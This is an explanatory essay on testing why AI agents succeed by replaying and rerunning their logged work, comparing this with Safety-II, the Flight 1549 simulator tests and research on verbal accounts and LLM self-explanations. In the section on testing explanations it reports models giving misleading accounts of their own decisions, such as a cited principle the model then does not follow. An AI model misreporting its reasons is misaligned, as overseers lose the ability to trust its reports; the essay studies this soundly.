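# Rerunning and altering AI-performed tasks as evidence of why routine work succeeds

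## Learning from routine work, and what it means to rerun a task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model does a task in steps. The model calls a tool, such as a database query or a web search, reads the result and chooses the next step. One complete attempt at the task is called a run. An engineer can often restart a finished run from some point with one thing changed, then compare the outcomes. Any difference is evidence about what the work depended on, and it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

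Researchers have so far used the method mainly on failures. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the step at which a customer-support agent went wrong and issued a refund it should have denied. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar method to evaluate diagnoses of agent failures. But most runs of a working agent succeed, and the reasons matter to anyone who plans to shorten its instructions, swap its model or drop a check that never seems to catch anything. Safety researchers who study people encountered the same imbalance much earlier.

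### Why study work that goes well

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, named the two outlooks Safety-I and Safety-II. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) describes Safety-I as the usual view, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. An organisation that holds this view waits for an accident or a recognised risk, looks for the cause, and removes it or puts a barrier in its way. In Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, and the subject of study is ordinary work. The first argument for Safety-II is that a procedure that fails once in 10,000 times goes right the other 9,999 times, yet the agencies, databases and investigative methods nearly all deal with the single failure. Safety-I also measures safety by counting failures, so a hospital has less to count as it becomes safer, and a perfectly safe one would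 yield no data.

Safety-I assumes that a system works in one way when it succeeds and in another when it fails. Hollnagel and his co-authors make the more contestable claim that success and failure have the same causes. Clinicians constantly adjust to shortages of time, information or equipment. These adjustments nearly always work, but occasionally several of them combine badly. If so, an investigator who studies only accidents will blame habits that kept patients safe on every other day. Surfing Complexity's *The normal work of creating reliability*, a blog post on software operations, likens this approach to studying lottery winners to learn how to win. The winners share habits, but far more losers have the same ones.

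Adjustment also creates a gap between work as imagined, which is the task as its planners picture it, and work as done, which is what happens under the conditions of the day. The Flight Safety Foundation describes this gap in aviation as one between the designers and managers who imagine the work and the pilots and maintenance technicians who do it. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from emergency departments, where the written instructions are based on having enough capacity for the patients who arrive. Clinicians cannot count on that, so they order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results and borrow space from other units.

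Their other example is an anecdote about a hospital secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients' blood-thinning medication around surgery, although nobody had assigned the secretary this task. When a treatment plan departed from standard practice, the secretary phoned the physicians to ask whether they had meant it. Someone who read only the hospital's procedures would credit the official protocol for a good record, and a manager could reassign the secretary without knowing that this removed a safeguard. The checklist also shouldn't be treated as a deviation to correct. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, warns that treating work as imagined as the correct standard and looking for departures from it is itself Safety-I thinking.

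Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, objects to Safety-II on the grounds that Safety-I is a strawman, since safety research contains many schools and none of them holds quite that view. Verhagen and colleagues add that there is little evidence of benefit, since researchers describe everyday work in great detail and then struggle to show that the process improved. Deutsch, Van and Mossburg (2022) accept in *Resilient Healthcare and the Safety-I and Safety-II Frameworks* that a rigid protocol may be the right tool for stable, well-understood tasks. These objections concern Safety-II as a programme for managing hospitals. They don't refute the narrower point that somebody who wants to know why routine work succeeds has to look at routine work.

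Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that accidents are easy to notice but hard to explain, whereas everyday success can be described in fairly simple terms and is hard to notice only because people have stopped looking. That is plausible for describing success but much less so for identifying its causes. In the same white paper, they concede in discussing budgets that nobody can prove a precaution was the reason an accident did not happen. An accident has to get past every safeguard, so each one that failed was part of the cause, and the investigator has wreckage to examine. A success needs only one safeguard to hold, or none if there was no threat. When several were in place, the good result looks the same whichever of them prevented the accident. Interviews and field observation, which Hollnagel recommends, can describe routine work, but someone still has to judge what would have happened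 otherwise.

### Re-flying Flight 1549

The direct way to settle such a question is to do the same work again without the safeguard. This is possible for some human work, though people often assume otherwise, because a flight simulator can repeat the same emergency as often as an instructor likes. The investigation of US Airways Flight 1549 is the strongest counterexample to that assumption. In January 2009 the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines at about 3,000 feet. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, ditched in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone on board survived.

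The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had pilots test in simulators whether the aeroplane could have reached a runway instead. In April 2009 its working group, with members from Airbus, US Airways, the pilots' association and the French accident bureau, spent three days at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. They programmed the simulators with the accident flight's winds, temperature, weight, balance and path up to the loss of thrust. Starting just before that loss, the pilots made 20 attempts to reach LaGuardia or Teterboro, a nearby airport in New Jersey. The investigators discarded five attempts because of poor data or simulator faults. In eight of the other 15, the pilot turned back at once and landed. Runway 13 at LaGuardia had the best results, with five successes in seven attempts, compared with two in six on LaGuardia's runway 22 and one in two at Teterboro.

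Some of the press read this as a verdict. CBS News, in *NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia*, reported that the aeroplane would barely have made it back if it had turned immediately. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) quotes a filing in which Airbus called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible", though Airbus also thought the pilots had made the right decision.

The pilots in Toulouse were fully briefed, so they knew what was about to happen and what they would do about it. Sullenberger and his crew first had to find out how much thrust remained and then choose among bad options. The investigators tried to account for the time this took by adding a delay. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning for runway 13 and did not reach it. The board concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival.

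That conclusion is probably right, but the delayed run supports it less than it seems to. It was a single attempt, and two of the seven attempts at the same runway without any delay had also failed. The 35 seconds were the investigators' estimate of how long an unwarned crew needs to think, which they had to add because they could not make the pilots forget what they knew. Sullenberger would have been an even worse subject because he had lived through the event. Using crews who expected an ordinary training session would have been fairer, but each crew could have served only once, and the result would have been about A320 pilots in general.

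The pilots' foreknowledge is less of a problem in another set of the Toulouse flights. The aircraft's certification for ditching assumed that it would descend onto the water at half a degree below the horizontal, but the real flight came down at 3.4 degrees. In 11 of 12 usable attempts at the shallow angle, the aircraft came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot using a special technique did better. Because most of the briefed pilots missed the angle they were aiming for, the steep touchdown was hardly peculiar to the captain, although the board found that his low airspeed contributed to it.

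### The parts of an agent's run

An agent's work is easier to rerun. In an invented example, a company's agent pays suppliers' invoices and must not pay duplicates. Its instructions are to check the payment ledger, the company's list of past payments, before it pays. The payment tool also rejects any invoice number it has already processed. The agent almost never pays an invoice twice.

At each step the model receives a context, which is all the input it has when it decides, including the instructions, the invoice and the results of earlier tool calls. It returns an action, such as a ledger query. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the action and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats. The environment is what the agent acts on, here the ledger, the bank account and the suppliers. The log records what the model received, what it did and what came back. Anthropic's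 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the invoice agent, the outcome is the money that left the account.

Shah puts the same structure into symbols. A run is a sequence

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y],

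where aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the result that the tool returns, and y is a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome. The state sₖ is exactly what the agent decides from at step k: its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full history of messages. The model draws aₖ from a probability distribution π(· | sₖ), so the same state can lead to different actions on different occasions. Nothing outside sₖ and the model enters the decision. An engineer who has both can put the agent back at step k, and no such list exists of what was in Sullenberger's mind when he gave up on LaGuardia.

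| Part of the run | In the invoice example | Can an engineer copy it and start again? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chooses each step | Yes, while the same version remains available |
| Context | Instructions, invoice, ledger results so far | Yes, word for word, if the log is complete |
| Tools and harness | Ledger query, payment tool, connecting program | The code, yes; payments already sent, no |
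| Environment | Ledger, bank account, suppliers | The ledger from a saved copy; the bank and suppliers only as stand-ins |
| Log | Record of every step | Yes, but it holds only what someone set it to record |

Restoring the environment takes the most care. The agents in *ReplayRCA* work in a deterministic environment, where the same actions always produce the same results. To return to a given step, the software re-executes every recorded action from the beginning and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte before changing anything. The invoice agent's real environment would fail that check within minutes, because other people post to the ledger all day. Worse, re-executing its actions would send the payments again. Shah uses mock tools and leaves real ones with side effects out of scope. A rerun of the invoice agent would similarly use a saved copy of the ledger and a payment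 tool that records payments without sending money.

Once that is in place, the difficulties of Toulouse mostly disappear. The agent has no memory of the first run, because the model does not learn from the task while doing it and the restored context contains no trace of what came later, so nobody has to guess at a delay to stand in for surprise. Some agents keep notes between tasks, and an engineer has to reset these too, as part of the environment. Because the model's choices vary, the engineer can also start as many copies from the same state as the budget allows. In *ReplayRCA*, the same agent continues five times after a substituted action and five times after its own original action, to help distinguish the effect of the change from ordinary variation.

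Experimenters can edit an AI's run much more finely than a simulator allows, since no one can remove a single page of a briefing from a pilot's memory. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies agents that search for documents. At each search step, the experimenters delete one of the ten documents returned, keep everything before that point identical, and let the agent carry on, repeating this for each of the ten. The paper attributes any change in the agent's later behavior entirely to the missing document. That goes too far for a model that might have chosen differently anyway, but comparison with unedited reruns can correct for it.

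Hollnagel and his co-authors would have a deeper reservation. They doubt that anyone can understand complex work by taking it apart, since outcomes may arise from passing conditions such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between departments. In a hospital those conditions are gone by the time anyone asks, but in an agent's run much of the equivalent is text in the context, which a good log preserves. They also worry that parts act in combination. This applies to agents too, and changing one item at a time can miss these combined effects.

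The company's invoice agent almost never pays a bill twice, and there are several possible reasons. In the work as imagined by the company's procedures, the agent follows its instruction to check the ledger and stops duplicates there. In practice, the agent may often skip the check while the payment tool catches the repeats. The model might also check the ledger without being told to, or suppliers might rarely send the same bill twice. The accounts would look equally clean in every case, and the logs would show how often the agent queries the ledger but not whether the query made any difference. The reason would affect whether the agent still avoids duplicate payments if someone deleted the ledger instruction to shorten the prompt, or if a supplier sent an old bill under a new invoice number, which the payment tool would accept.

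## What people and AI agents can say about their own work

The company could ask its invoice agent, or the clerks who did the job before, why the agent so rarely pays a bill twice. Their answers would be verbal accounts, meaning what someone says about how and why they did a piece of work. Psychologists have argued for decades over how to collect such accounts from people and how far to trust them, and many of their arguments carry over to language models.

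### The critical decision method

Someone who asks an expert for a general description of a job is likely to hear the official procedure. The critical decision method avoids this by asking the expert about a single real event. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while interviewing fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire, for the US Army Research Institute. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) set out the procedure, but the usual reference is a 1989 paper by Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor.

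The interviewer and the expert first choose a recent incident, usually from the past three months, in which experience mattered and a less seasoned person might have failed. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts only for clarification. They then go back over it and build a timeline, often with a map that the expert draws. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to the older method that Klein adapted, includes in the timeline what the person noticed and thought as well as physical events such as an alarm.

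Working from the timeline, the interviewer asks about moments when the expert's understanding of the situation changed. For example, a commander might have realised that a fire was too advanced to put out and that the crew had to evacuate the building instead. The interviewer asks what the commander saw or heard just then, such as the colour of the smoke, and also what they expected to happen and were trying to achieve. The interviewer then asks about points where somebody could have acted differently, and why the expert didn't choose the other options. Further questions cover similar past incidents, mistakes, and information the expert wanted but didn't have. In a study of wildland firefighters, the interviewers asked what might have happened if someone had not taken a particular action. This is like a rerun with one thing changed, except that the expert has to imagine the result.

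The commanders seldom reported comparing options. One of them, who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, thought of the usual harness and realised it would not work. He rejected a second piece of equipment in the same way, then thought through a ladder belt and used it. Klein and MacGregor call this recognition-primed decision making, in which an expert recognises a familiar type of situation and the usual response comes to mind. They concede that people who decide this way will find it hard to say what they based the decision on, which helps to explain why so many of the interview questions are about cues.

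Klein and MacGregor also warn that vivid events come to mind more easily, which biases the incidents an expert chooses to describe. A more basic problem for studying everyday success is that *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Gary Klein's website, presents the method as a way to study non-routine events. A clerk's processing of a routine invoice would not qualify, and the clerk would hardly remember it.

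### What nurses told the interviewers

The best-known demonstration of the method comes from neonatal intensive care. Experienced nurses could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before laboratory tests confirmed it, but they tended to put this down to intuition. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed such nurses about particular babies and compiled a list of concrete signs, some of which were not in the medical literature of the time. According to the grant record at Grantome, a research funding database, the plan was to summarise the interviews in a profile and have highly experienced and novice nurses evaluate it. That would test whether other nurses find the account valid and useful, but not whether the original nurses had reacted to the listed signs.

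*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) shows more clearly how the method turns stories into data. It examines how nurses recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a baby's bowel. The early signs are faint and easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Militello recruited 19 nurses from three hospitals. Managers had nominated 14 of them as experts, all with at least five years in neonatal intensive care, and the other five had one to three years. In interviews lasting one and a half to two hours, the nurses first described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, then one in which they had suspected it wrongly, and then one in which they had missed it.

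Militello divided the stories at each point where the nurse's assessment changed, which gave 117 assessments, and recorded the cues and the level of concern at each. Two people coded a sample of 24 separately. They agreed well on the cues and the level of concern, with a kappa of about 0.81 for both (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but only moderately on what the nurse had done, at 0.50. The cues fell into three groups:

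- early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, traces of blood in the stool and stomach contents left over from the last feed
- signs of infection, such as a change of colour, more pauses in breathing, or simply the look of the baby
- late signs, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen and visible blood

Experienced nurses watched more closely when they saw one or two early gut signs. When they saw two or more along with signs of infection, they usually called a doctor so that feeding could stop, and any late sign needed immediate attention. Nursing textbooks mostly listed the signs without separating early from late. The nurses considered the signs together, and single signs were poor guides. For example, they mentioned a swelling belly in 29 per cent of assessments at the lowest of four levels of concern, 45 per cent at the second, 44 per cent at the third and 19 per cent at the highest.

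Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the newer nurses, and suggested that two years on the job may be enough to learn the strategies. Both groups may instead have been repeating what nurses on such wards tell one another about the disease, and the interviews cannot show which explanation is right. They also cannot show how often the same signs appeared in babies who stayed well. Militello notes that nearly all the early signs are likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay.

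Some evidence suggests that interviews of this kind produce useful knowledge. In her doctoral thesis, *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) reports that training built on similar interviews improved paediatricians' recognition of sepsis and their patients' outcomes. If so, the cues are good signs of illness. But a cue can predict illness well without being the one that alerted a particular nurse on a particular night, and someone asking why the work succeeded needs to know what alerted the nurse.

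### Whether people know why they acted

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised the main doubt about such accounts in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it. In another study, people judged a job applicant whose file the experimenters had varied. Their accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had not seen the file, and both were wrong for most of the judgements.

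Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people apply a common theory of what usually causes such behaviour, so their answer is right when the real cause is also the plausible one. This would explain how an account can be sincere, fluent and often correct while adding little to what an informed stranger could have guessed. It also makes the accuracy of an account hard to judge from the account itself. Nisbett and Wilson could tell that the shoppers were wrong because the researchers had controlled what was on the table.

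Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's test was unfair, because the experimenters could detect an influence by comparing many people, while each participant had made only one choice and had nothing to compare it with. They also complained that the claim was hard to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any accurate report to the participant holding a theory that happened to be correct. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a distinction that has held up better. People can report what they were attending to, especially if they think aloud as they work or speak soon afterwards. They do badly when asked about things they never attended to, or for general reasons long after the event.

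The critical decision method only partly meets those conditions. It asks about a specific event and what the person noticed, but it does so months later. Careful questioning may recover some of what the person has forgotten. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated an experiment in which people choose between two photographs and the experimenter secretly hands them the one they rejected. In the original, people missed about 80 per cent of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. When a trained interviewer first helped participants describe how they had chosen, they detected 80 per cent of the swaps. So an interviewer can improve a person's memory of a choice a good deal. But this does not show that the remembered considerations caused the choice. The shoppers could have described their inspection of the stockings in perfect detail without learning anything about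 the effect of position.

### Three accounts an agent can give

An agent can account for its work in three ways, each drawing on different information. Many models write out reasoning before they act. An engineer can also question the agent in the same session at the end of the run, or give a model the log to read in a new session.

| Account | What the model has when it writes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
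| Reasoning during the run | The context at that step, before the action and its result | Later events, and any influence on the choice that never reaches the text |
| Answer in the same session | The whole run so far, including the outcome, and the question | Sometimes the reasoning from earlier steps, if the harness has dropped it |
| Answer from a new session | Whatever the log contains, possibly for many runs at once | Everything that nobody recorded |

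Reasoning during the run resembles thinking aloud, except that the text becomes part of the context for the next action, so it can influence the choice as well as describe it. If the invoice agent writes that it should look for an earlier payment, writing this makes it more likely to query the ledger. But the reasoning may leave out things that affected the choice. The payment tool's description, for example, might have made the agent careful without appearing in the reasoning.

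A model that explains a payment in the same session answers with hindsight, because its context already contains the successful payment and the wording of the question. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that such answers are unlikely to reflect real introspection, because a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text and has no access to the processes behind its earlier output. Taken literally, the claim of no access is too strong. A model that continues a session either processes the earlier text again or reuses stored intermediate results, and either way some of the calculation behind the payment is available to it. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model can describe that calculation accurately.

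If a new session only reads the log, its report is an outsider's when a different model does the reading. If the same model reads a complete log, it receives nearly the same text it had in the original session, presented as a document instead of as its own earlier turns. An agent has no private memory of the work to set it apart from a careful reader, so the gap between participant and observer is much narrower than it is for a nurse. The reader may even have an advantage, since it can compare a hundred runs.

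### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Researchers can score a model's explanation, without determining what happens inside the model, by testing whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered inputs. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model decides that a patient probably has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. An observer who believes this will expect a different answer for a much younger but otherwise identical patient. The researchers then give the model the altered case and check the observer's prediction. The method works equally well whether the original answer was right or wrong, so it suits the study of routine success.

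Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the gain from explanations. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the first model's answer and the altered question, and predicts the new answer once without the explanation and once with it. If Acc is the share of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (Acc with explanation − Acc without explanation) / (1 − Acc without explanation).

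The denominator is the room for improvement. If a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so NSG is 30 per cent. Zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions less accurate.

The team tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on yes-or-no judgements about such matters as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Each altered case was another case from the same data that differed in at most two features, which kept it realistic. Five predictor models made the guesses. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, for an NSG of 11 to 37 per cent. These are averages, and results varied widely by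 subject, from 43 per cent on diabetes to 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. They take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage looks real but small. In the GPT-5 family, where it was largest, the models' own explanations gave an NSG of 35.9 per cent and outside explanations gave 31.7 per cent, so an outside model that knew only the question and the answer supplied almost nine-tenths of the benefit. That is close to what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. The remaining advantage might come from the model's access to the particular decision, or merely from its general habits, which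 a new session of the same model would share.

The team classed between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An auditor who had read only the first explanation would have inferred a rule that the model does not follow.

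In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3) and general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They altered the questions, for example by changing "all" to "some". Explanations raised the prediction accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 points on average and that of a stronger judge by about 15. People who predicted GPT-4's answers also did better with explanations. Part of the large gain for AI judges is probably an artefact. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy was only 0.405 on one set of yes-or-no questions, worse than random guessing, presumably because the judges could decline to guess and a refusal counted against them. Explanations may have made the judges more willing to answer as well as better informed.

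Hong and Roth also compared reasoning written before the answer with a justification written afterwards, and the two did about equally well. With the weaker judge, the mean gain was 0.302 for prior reasoning and 0.315 for later justification. With the stronger judge, the gains were 0.149 and 0.156. Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining later matters a great deal for people but made little difference in this test. However, the questions needed only a few steps of reasoning, and a justification written after a hundred-step run could omit much more.

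In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to classify film reviews or judge how one sentence related to another, and then to make the smallest edit to the text that would change their own answer. The researchers gave each model its edited text to see whether its answer changed. Larger models succeeded much more often, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate. That may partly reflect skill at the task rather than self-knowledge, since any competent editor can make a favourable review unfavourable without knowing much about the reader.

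Their comparison of three ways of prompting is more informative. Keeping the classification and the edit in one conversation worked best in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task, which is modest evidence for questioning an agent in its original session. When the researchers had the model name its key reasons before editing, the edits were smaller and closer to the passages that human annotators had marked as important. But these edits changed the model's verdict less often, so they were less accurate explanations even though they looked better.

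Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind can establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model's process. A model can give different answers to the same input, and removing a comma can change its answer, so a failed prediction does not necessarily mean that the explanation was false. Mayne and colleagues measured part of this effect. They estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, whereas the actual figures were about 35 per cent for both. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but not most of it. All these experiments tested single answers, mostly to questions with two possible replies, and it is unclear how far the results extend to an agent making dozens of choices that depend on one another.

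### Asking the agent in practice

Some engineers ask the agent anyway and find it worthwhile. In *Just ask the model why*, Zhixuan Lai describes a telephone agent for homeowners' associations that had started hanging up on callers. A caller would give an address, the agent would look it up and ask how it could help, and if the caller replied "Thank you", the agent said goodbye and ended the call. Lai found the step in the log, copied the full request into a test page with the same model and settings, and got the same mistake. Lai then asked the model why it had ended the call. It replied that it had taken the thanks to mean that the caller was finished, and pointed to an instruction about callers who say goodbye or thank the agent and have no more questions. Lai added a rule that thanks alone do not end a call and reran the request, and the agent stayed on the line.

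Lai argues that a model can read its own context and identify the instruction it followed faster than an engineer can guess. In Lai's experience, the model has usually done what the prompt told it to do, so the prompt contains the relevant sentence. Asking the model takes only one more call, and the team uses the procedure so often that it has automated it.

The story supports asking the model as a way to get a hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence that the model's answer was true. The new rule told the agent not to hang up unless the caller was clearly finished, and such a direct instruction would probably have worked whatever had caused the mistake. To test the diagnosis, Lai could have left out the new rule, deleted the mention of thanks from the original sentence and repeated the call several times. Lai's method does have the engineer reproduce the behaviour before the change and rerun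 it afterwards, so it doesn't rely only on the model's answer.

### What accounts supply and reruns do not

A rerun can show whether the invoice agent pays more duplicates without the ledger instruction, but not what the instruction was for. The person who wrote it may have wanted a record of each check for the auditors, in which case an unchanged duplicate rate would be no reason to remove it. The easiest way to learn a purpose like this is to ask the person who had it. Klein's interviewers ask about goals at every shift in the story, because a commander who has switched from saving a building to evacuating it may continue some of the same actions.

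Accounts can also preserve the alternatives that someone considered. A payment log shows only that the agent paid. Repeated runs from the same point would show what else it might do, perhaps hold the invoice for a clerk in one run out of twenty, but not whether it considered that option in the original run. The agent's written reasoning sometimes shows this, and a person can often say which option they rejected and why, as the commander at the overpass could.

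Some of what people know never gets into a log. A nurse who responds to how a baby looks is using information that isn't in the chart, and a clerk may know that one supplier reissues its unpaid bills under new numbers every January. An AI agent has little such knowledge because it works from its context and what it learned in training, but the people around it have plenty. Without the clerk, nobody would think to include the January bills in a test.

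Accounts are perhaps most useful for deciding what to test. A set of instructions with 40 sentences allows 40 single deletions and 780 deletions of two at a time, not counting changes to the tools or the data. If the agent says that it paid because the ledger showed no earlier payment, an engineer can start by altering the ledger result and the instruction to check it. A wrong suggestion wastes a few runs. The greater risk is that the tests will miss the same causes that the account misses. No shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment would have proposed moving the stockings, so an engineer should also try some changes that nobody, including the agent, has suggested.

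## Exact replay, fresh rerun and edited rerun

An engineer who wants to try a change on the invoice agent can use the log of a finished run in three ways. In an exact replay, software plays back the recorded model outputs and tool results to show what happened, and the model decides nothing. In a fresh rerun, the unchanged agent starts from a chosen step of the logged run, the fork point, and makes every later decision again. Several fresh reruns show how often the same result would happen again. An edited rerun works the same way, except that the engineer changes one named thing, such as an instruction, a tool result or the model. If the results differ from those of the fresh reruns by more than chance would explain, the work depended on that thing. Researchers often use "replay" for all three. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, for example, consists mostly of reruns.

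### Playing back a recorded run

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes exact replay in ActiveGraph, a program for running agents. Whenever the agent calls a model, ActiveGraph computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entire request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions, and stores the model's reply under that hash. It stores tool results the same way, using a hash of the tool's name and arguments. To replay the run, ActiveGraph executes the agent's program again and returns the stored reply for each request whose hash matches a recorded one. The bundled demonstration, which researches three sample companies for an investor, includes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, but it finishes in under thirty seconds because every reply comes from a recording.

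ActiveGraph also has a strict mode, which compares the replayed events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. This catches programs that depend on something outside the log, such as the time of day. A clean strict replay shows that the program around the model is reproducible, given the stored replies. Nakajima calls it a proof that the run is reproducible, but accepts that running the agent live could turn out differently. If the invoice agent had caught a duplicate by a fluke that happens once in twenty attempts, the run would still replay perfectly every time, and counting those replays as successes would wrongly suggest that the agent never fails.

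Exact replay also can't show the engineer why the agent succeeded. ActiveGraph records which event triggered each later one, so the log of a payment would lead back through the ledger query to the arrival of the invoice. But the log shows only the sequence of events, and the agent might have paid whatever the ledger returned. To find out, the engineer has to give the model a different ledger result. That changes the request's fingerprint, so it matches no recorded reply. In its ordinary mode, ActiveGraph then makes a new call to the model, and the replay becomes an edited rerun from that point on.

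The same mechanism determines where an edited rerun has to begin. Every request includes the standing instructions, so if the engineer deletes the sentence about the ledger, no stored model reply matches and the whole run starts over. The engineer could instead keep the recorded actions up to the payment decision and delete the sentence only from there, but this is a much narrower test because the agent has already queried the ledger under the old instructions.

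### Five interventions on a run

Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each quantity depends on earlier ones through a fixed rule. The quantities are the states sₖ, the actions aₖ, the tool results oₖ and the final score y. The engineer supplies the function that computes y. Shah prefers a fixed scoring rule to a model acting as judge, since a judge adds its own errors. For the invoice agent, the score could be 1 if the company paid each bill at most once and 0 otherwise.

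An intervention, written do(·) as in causal statistics, sets one of these quantities instead of observing its value. The agent then makes every downstream decision again. The engineer repeats this K times and uses the K scores to estimate the distribution P(y | do). Shah's software offers five interventions.

| Intervention at step k | Invoice case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the step | The model chooses again, with nothing changed, whether to query the ledger | Whether the good result hung on a choice that could have gone the other way |
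| Force an action | The agent goes straight to payment without a query | Whether the check prevents duplicates |
| Replace a tool result | The ledger shows no earlier payment, although there was one | Whether the agent uses what the ledger returns |
| Edit the context | The engineer deletes the ledger instruction | Whether the agent needs that instruction |
| Swap the model | A cheaper model takes over once the invoice is open | Whether the success depends on this model |

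Redrawing a step is a fresh rerun from that step, which Shah calls the null intervention. Shah's method for assigning blame is based on it, but it can miss the reasons for success. If the agent queries the ledger in every run, redrawing that step produces the query again every time, so the measured effect is zero even if the query is the only thing that prevents duplicates. Redrawing reveals only the choices that the model sometimes makes differently. A reliable agent makes few of these, so an engineer who wants to know what its reliability depends on has to force a different choice or remove something.

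Forcing an action makes the model continue from a history containing a step it might never take by itself. Replacing the ledger result avoids this, since the agent makes its own query and only the answer is false. If the agent still holds back the repeat bill, it must be relying on something other than the ledger result, perhaps an old date on the invoice.

### Editing the agent's history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by something in its history should test the explanation with an edited rerun. The engineer keeps the environment as it was at the fork point and changes only what the agent reads about the past. They name four kinds of edit:

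- A repaired history corrects an earlier mistake. If the agent misread an amount as 1,500 instead of 15,000, the engineer fixes the figure wherever it appears in the agent's messages.
- A re-attributed history keeps the words but changes their apparent source. The note that a bill is unpaid reaches the agent as a ledger result in one rerun and as a clerk's message in another.
- A neutral history replaces the content with inert text of the same length, to separate the effect of what the history contained from the effect of its length.
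- A seeded history contains an error that the original lacked, such as an out-of-date balance.

Repairing the history can go wrong if the mistake also changed the environment. If the agent had entered the misread amount in the ledger, a corrected conversation would no longer match the ledger, and the agent would be in a situation that could never have arisen. The engineer would have to start the rerun from before the mistake, or repair the ledger too.

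Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, measured the effect of re-attribution. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they presented the identical text as a message from the user, the output of a calculator tool or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models, with 30 cases for each of 12 combinations of model and subject. The models explicitly rejected the statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared outside their own reasoning, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations.

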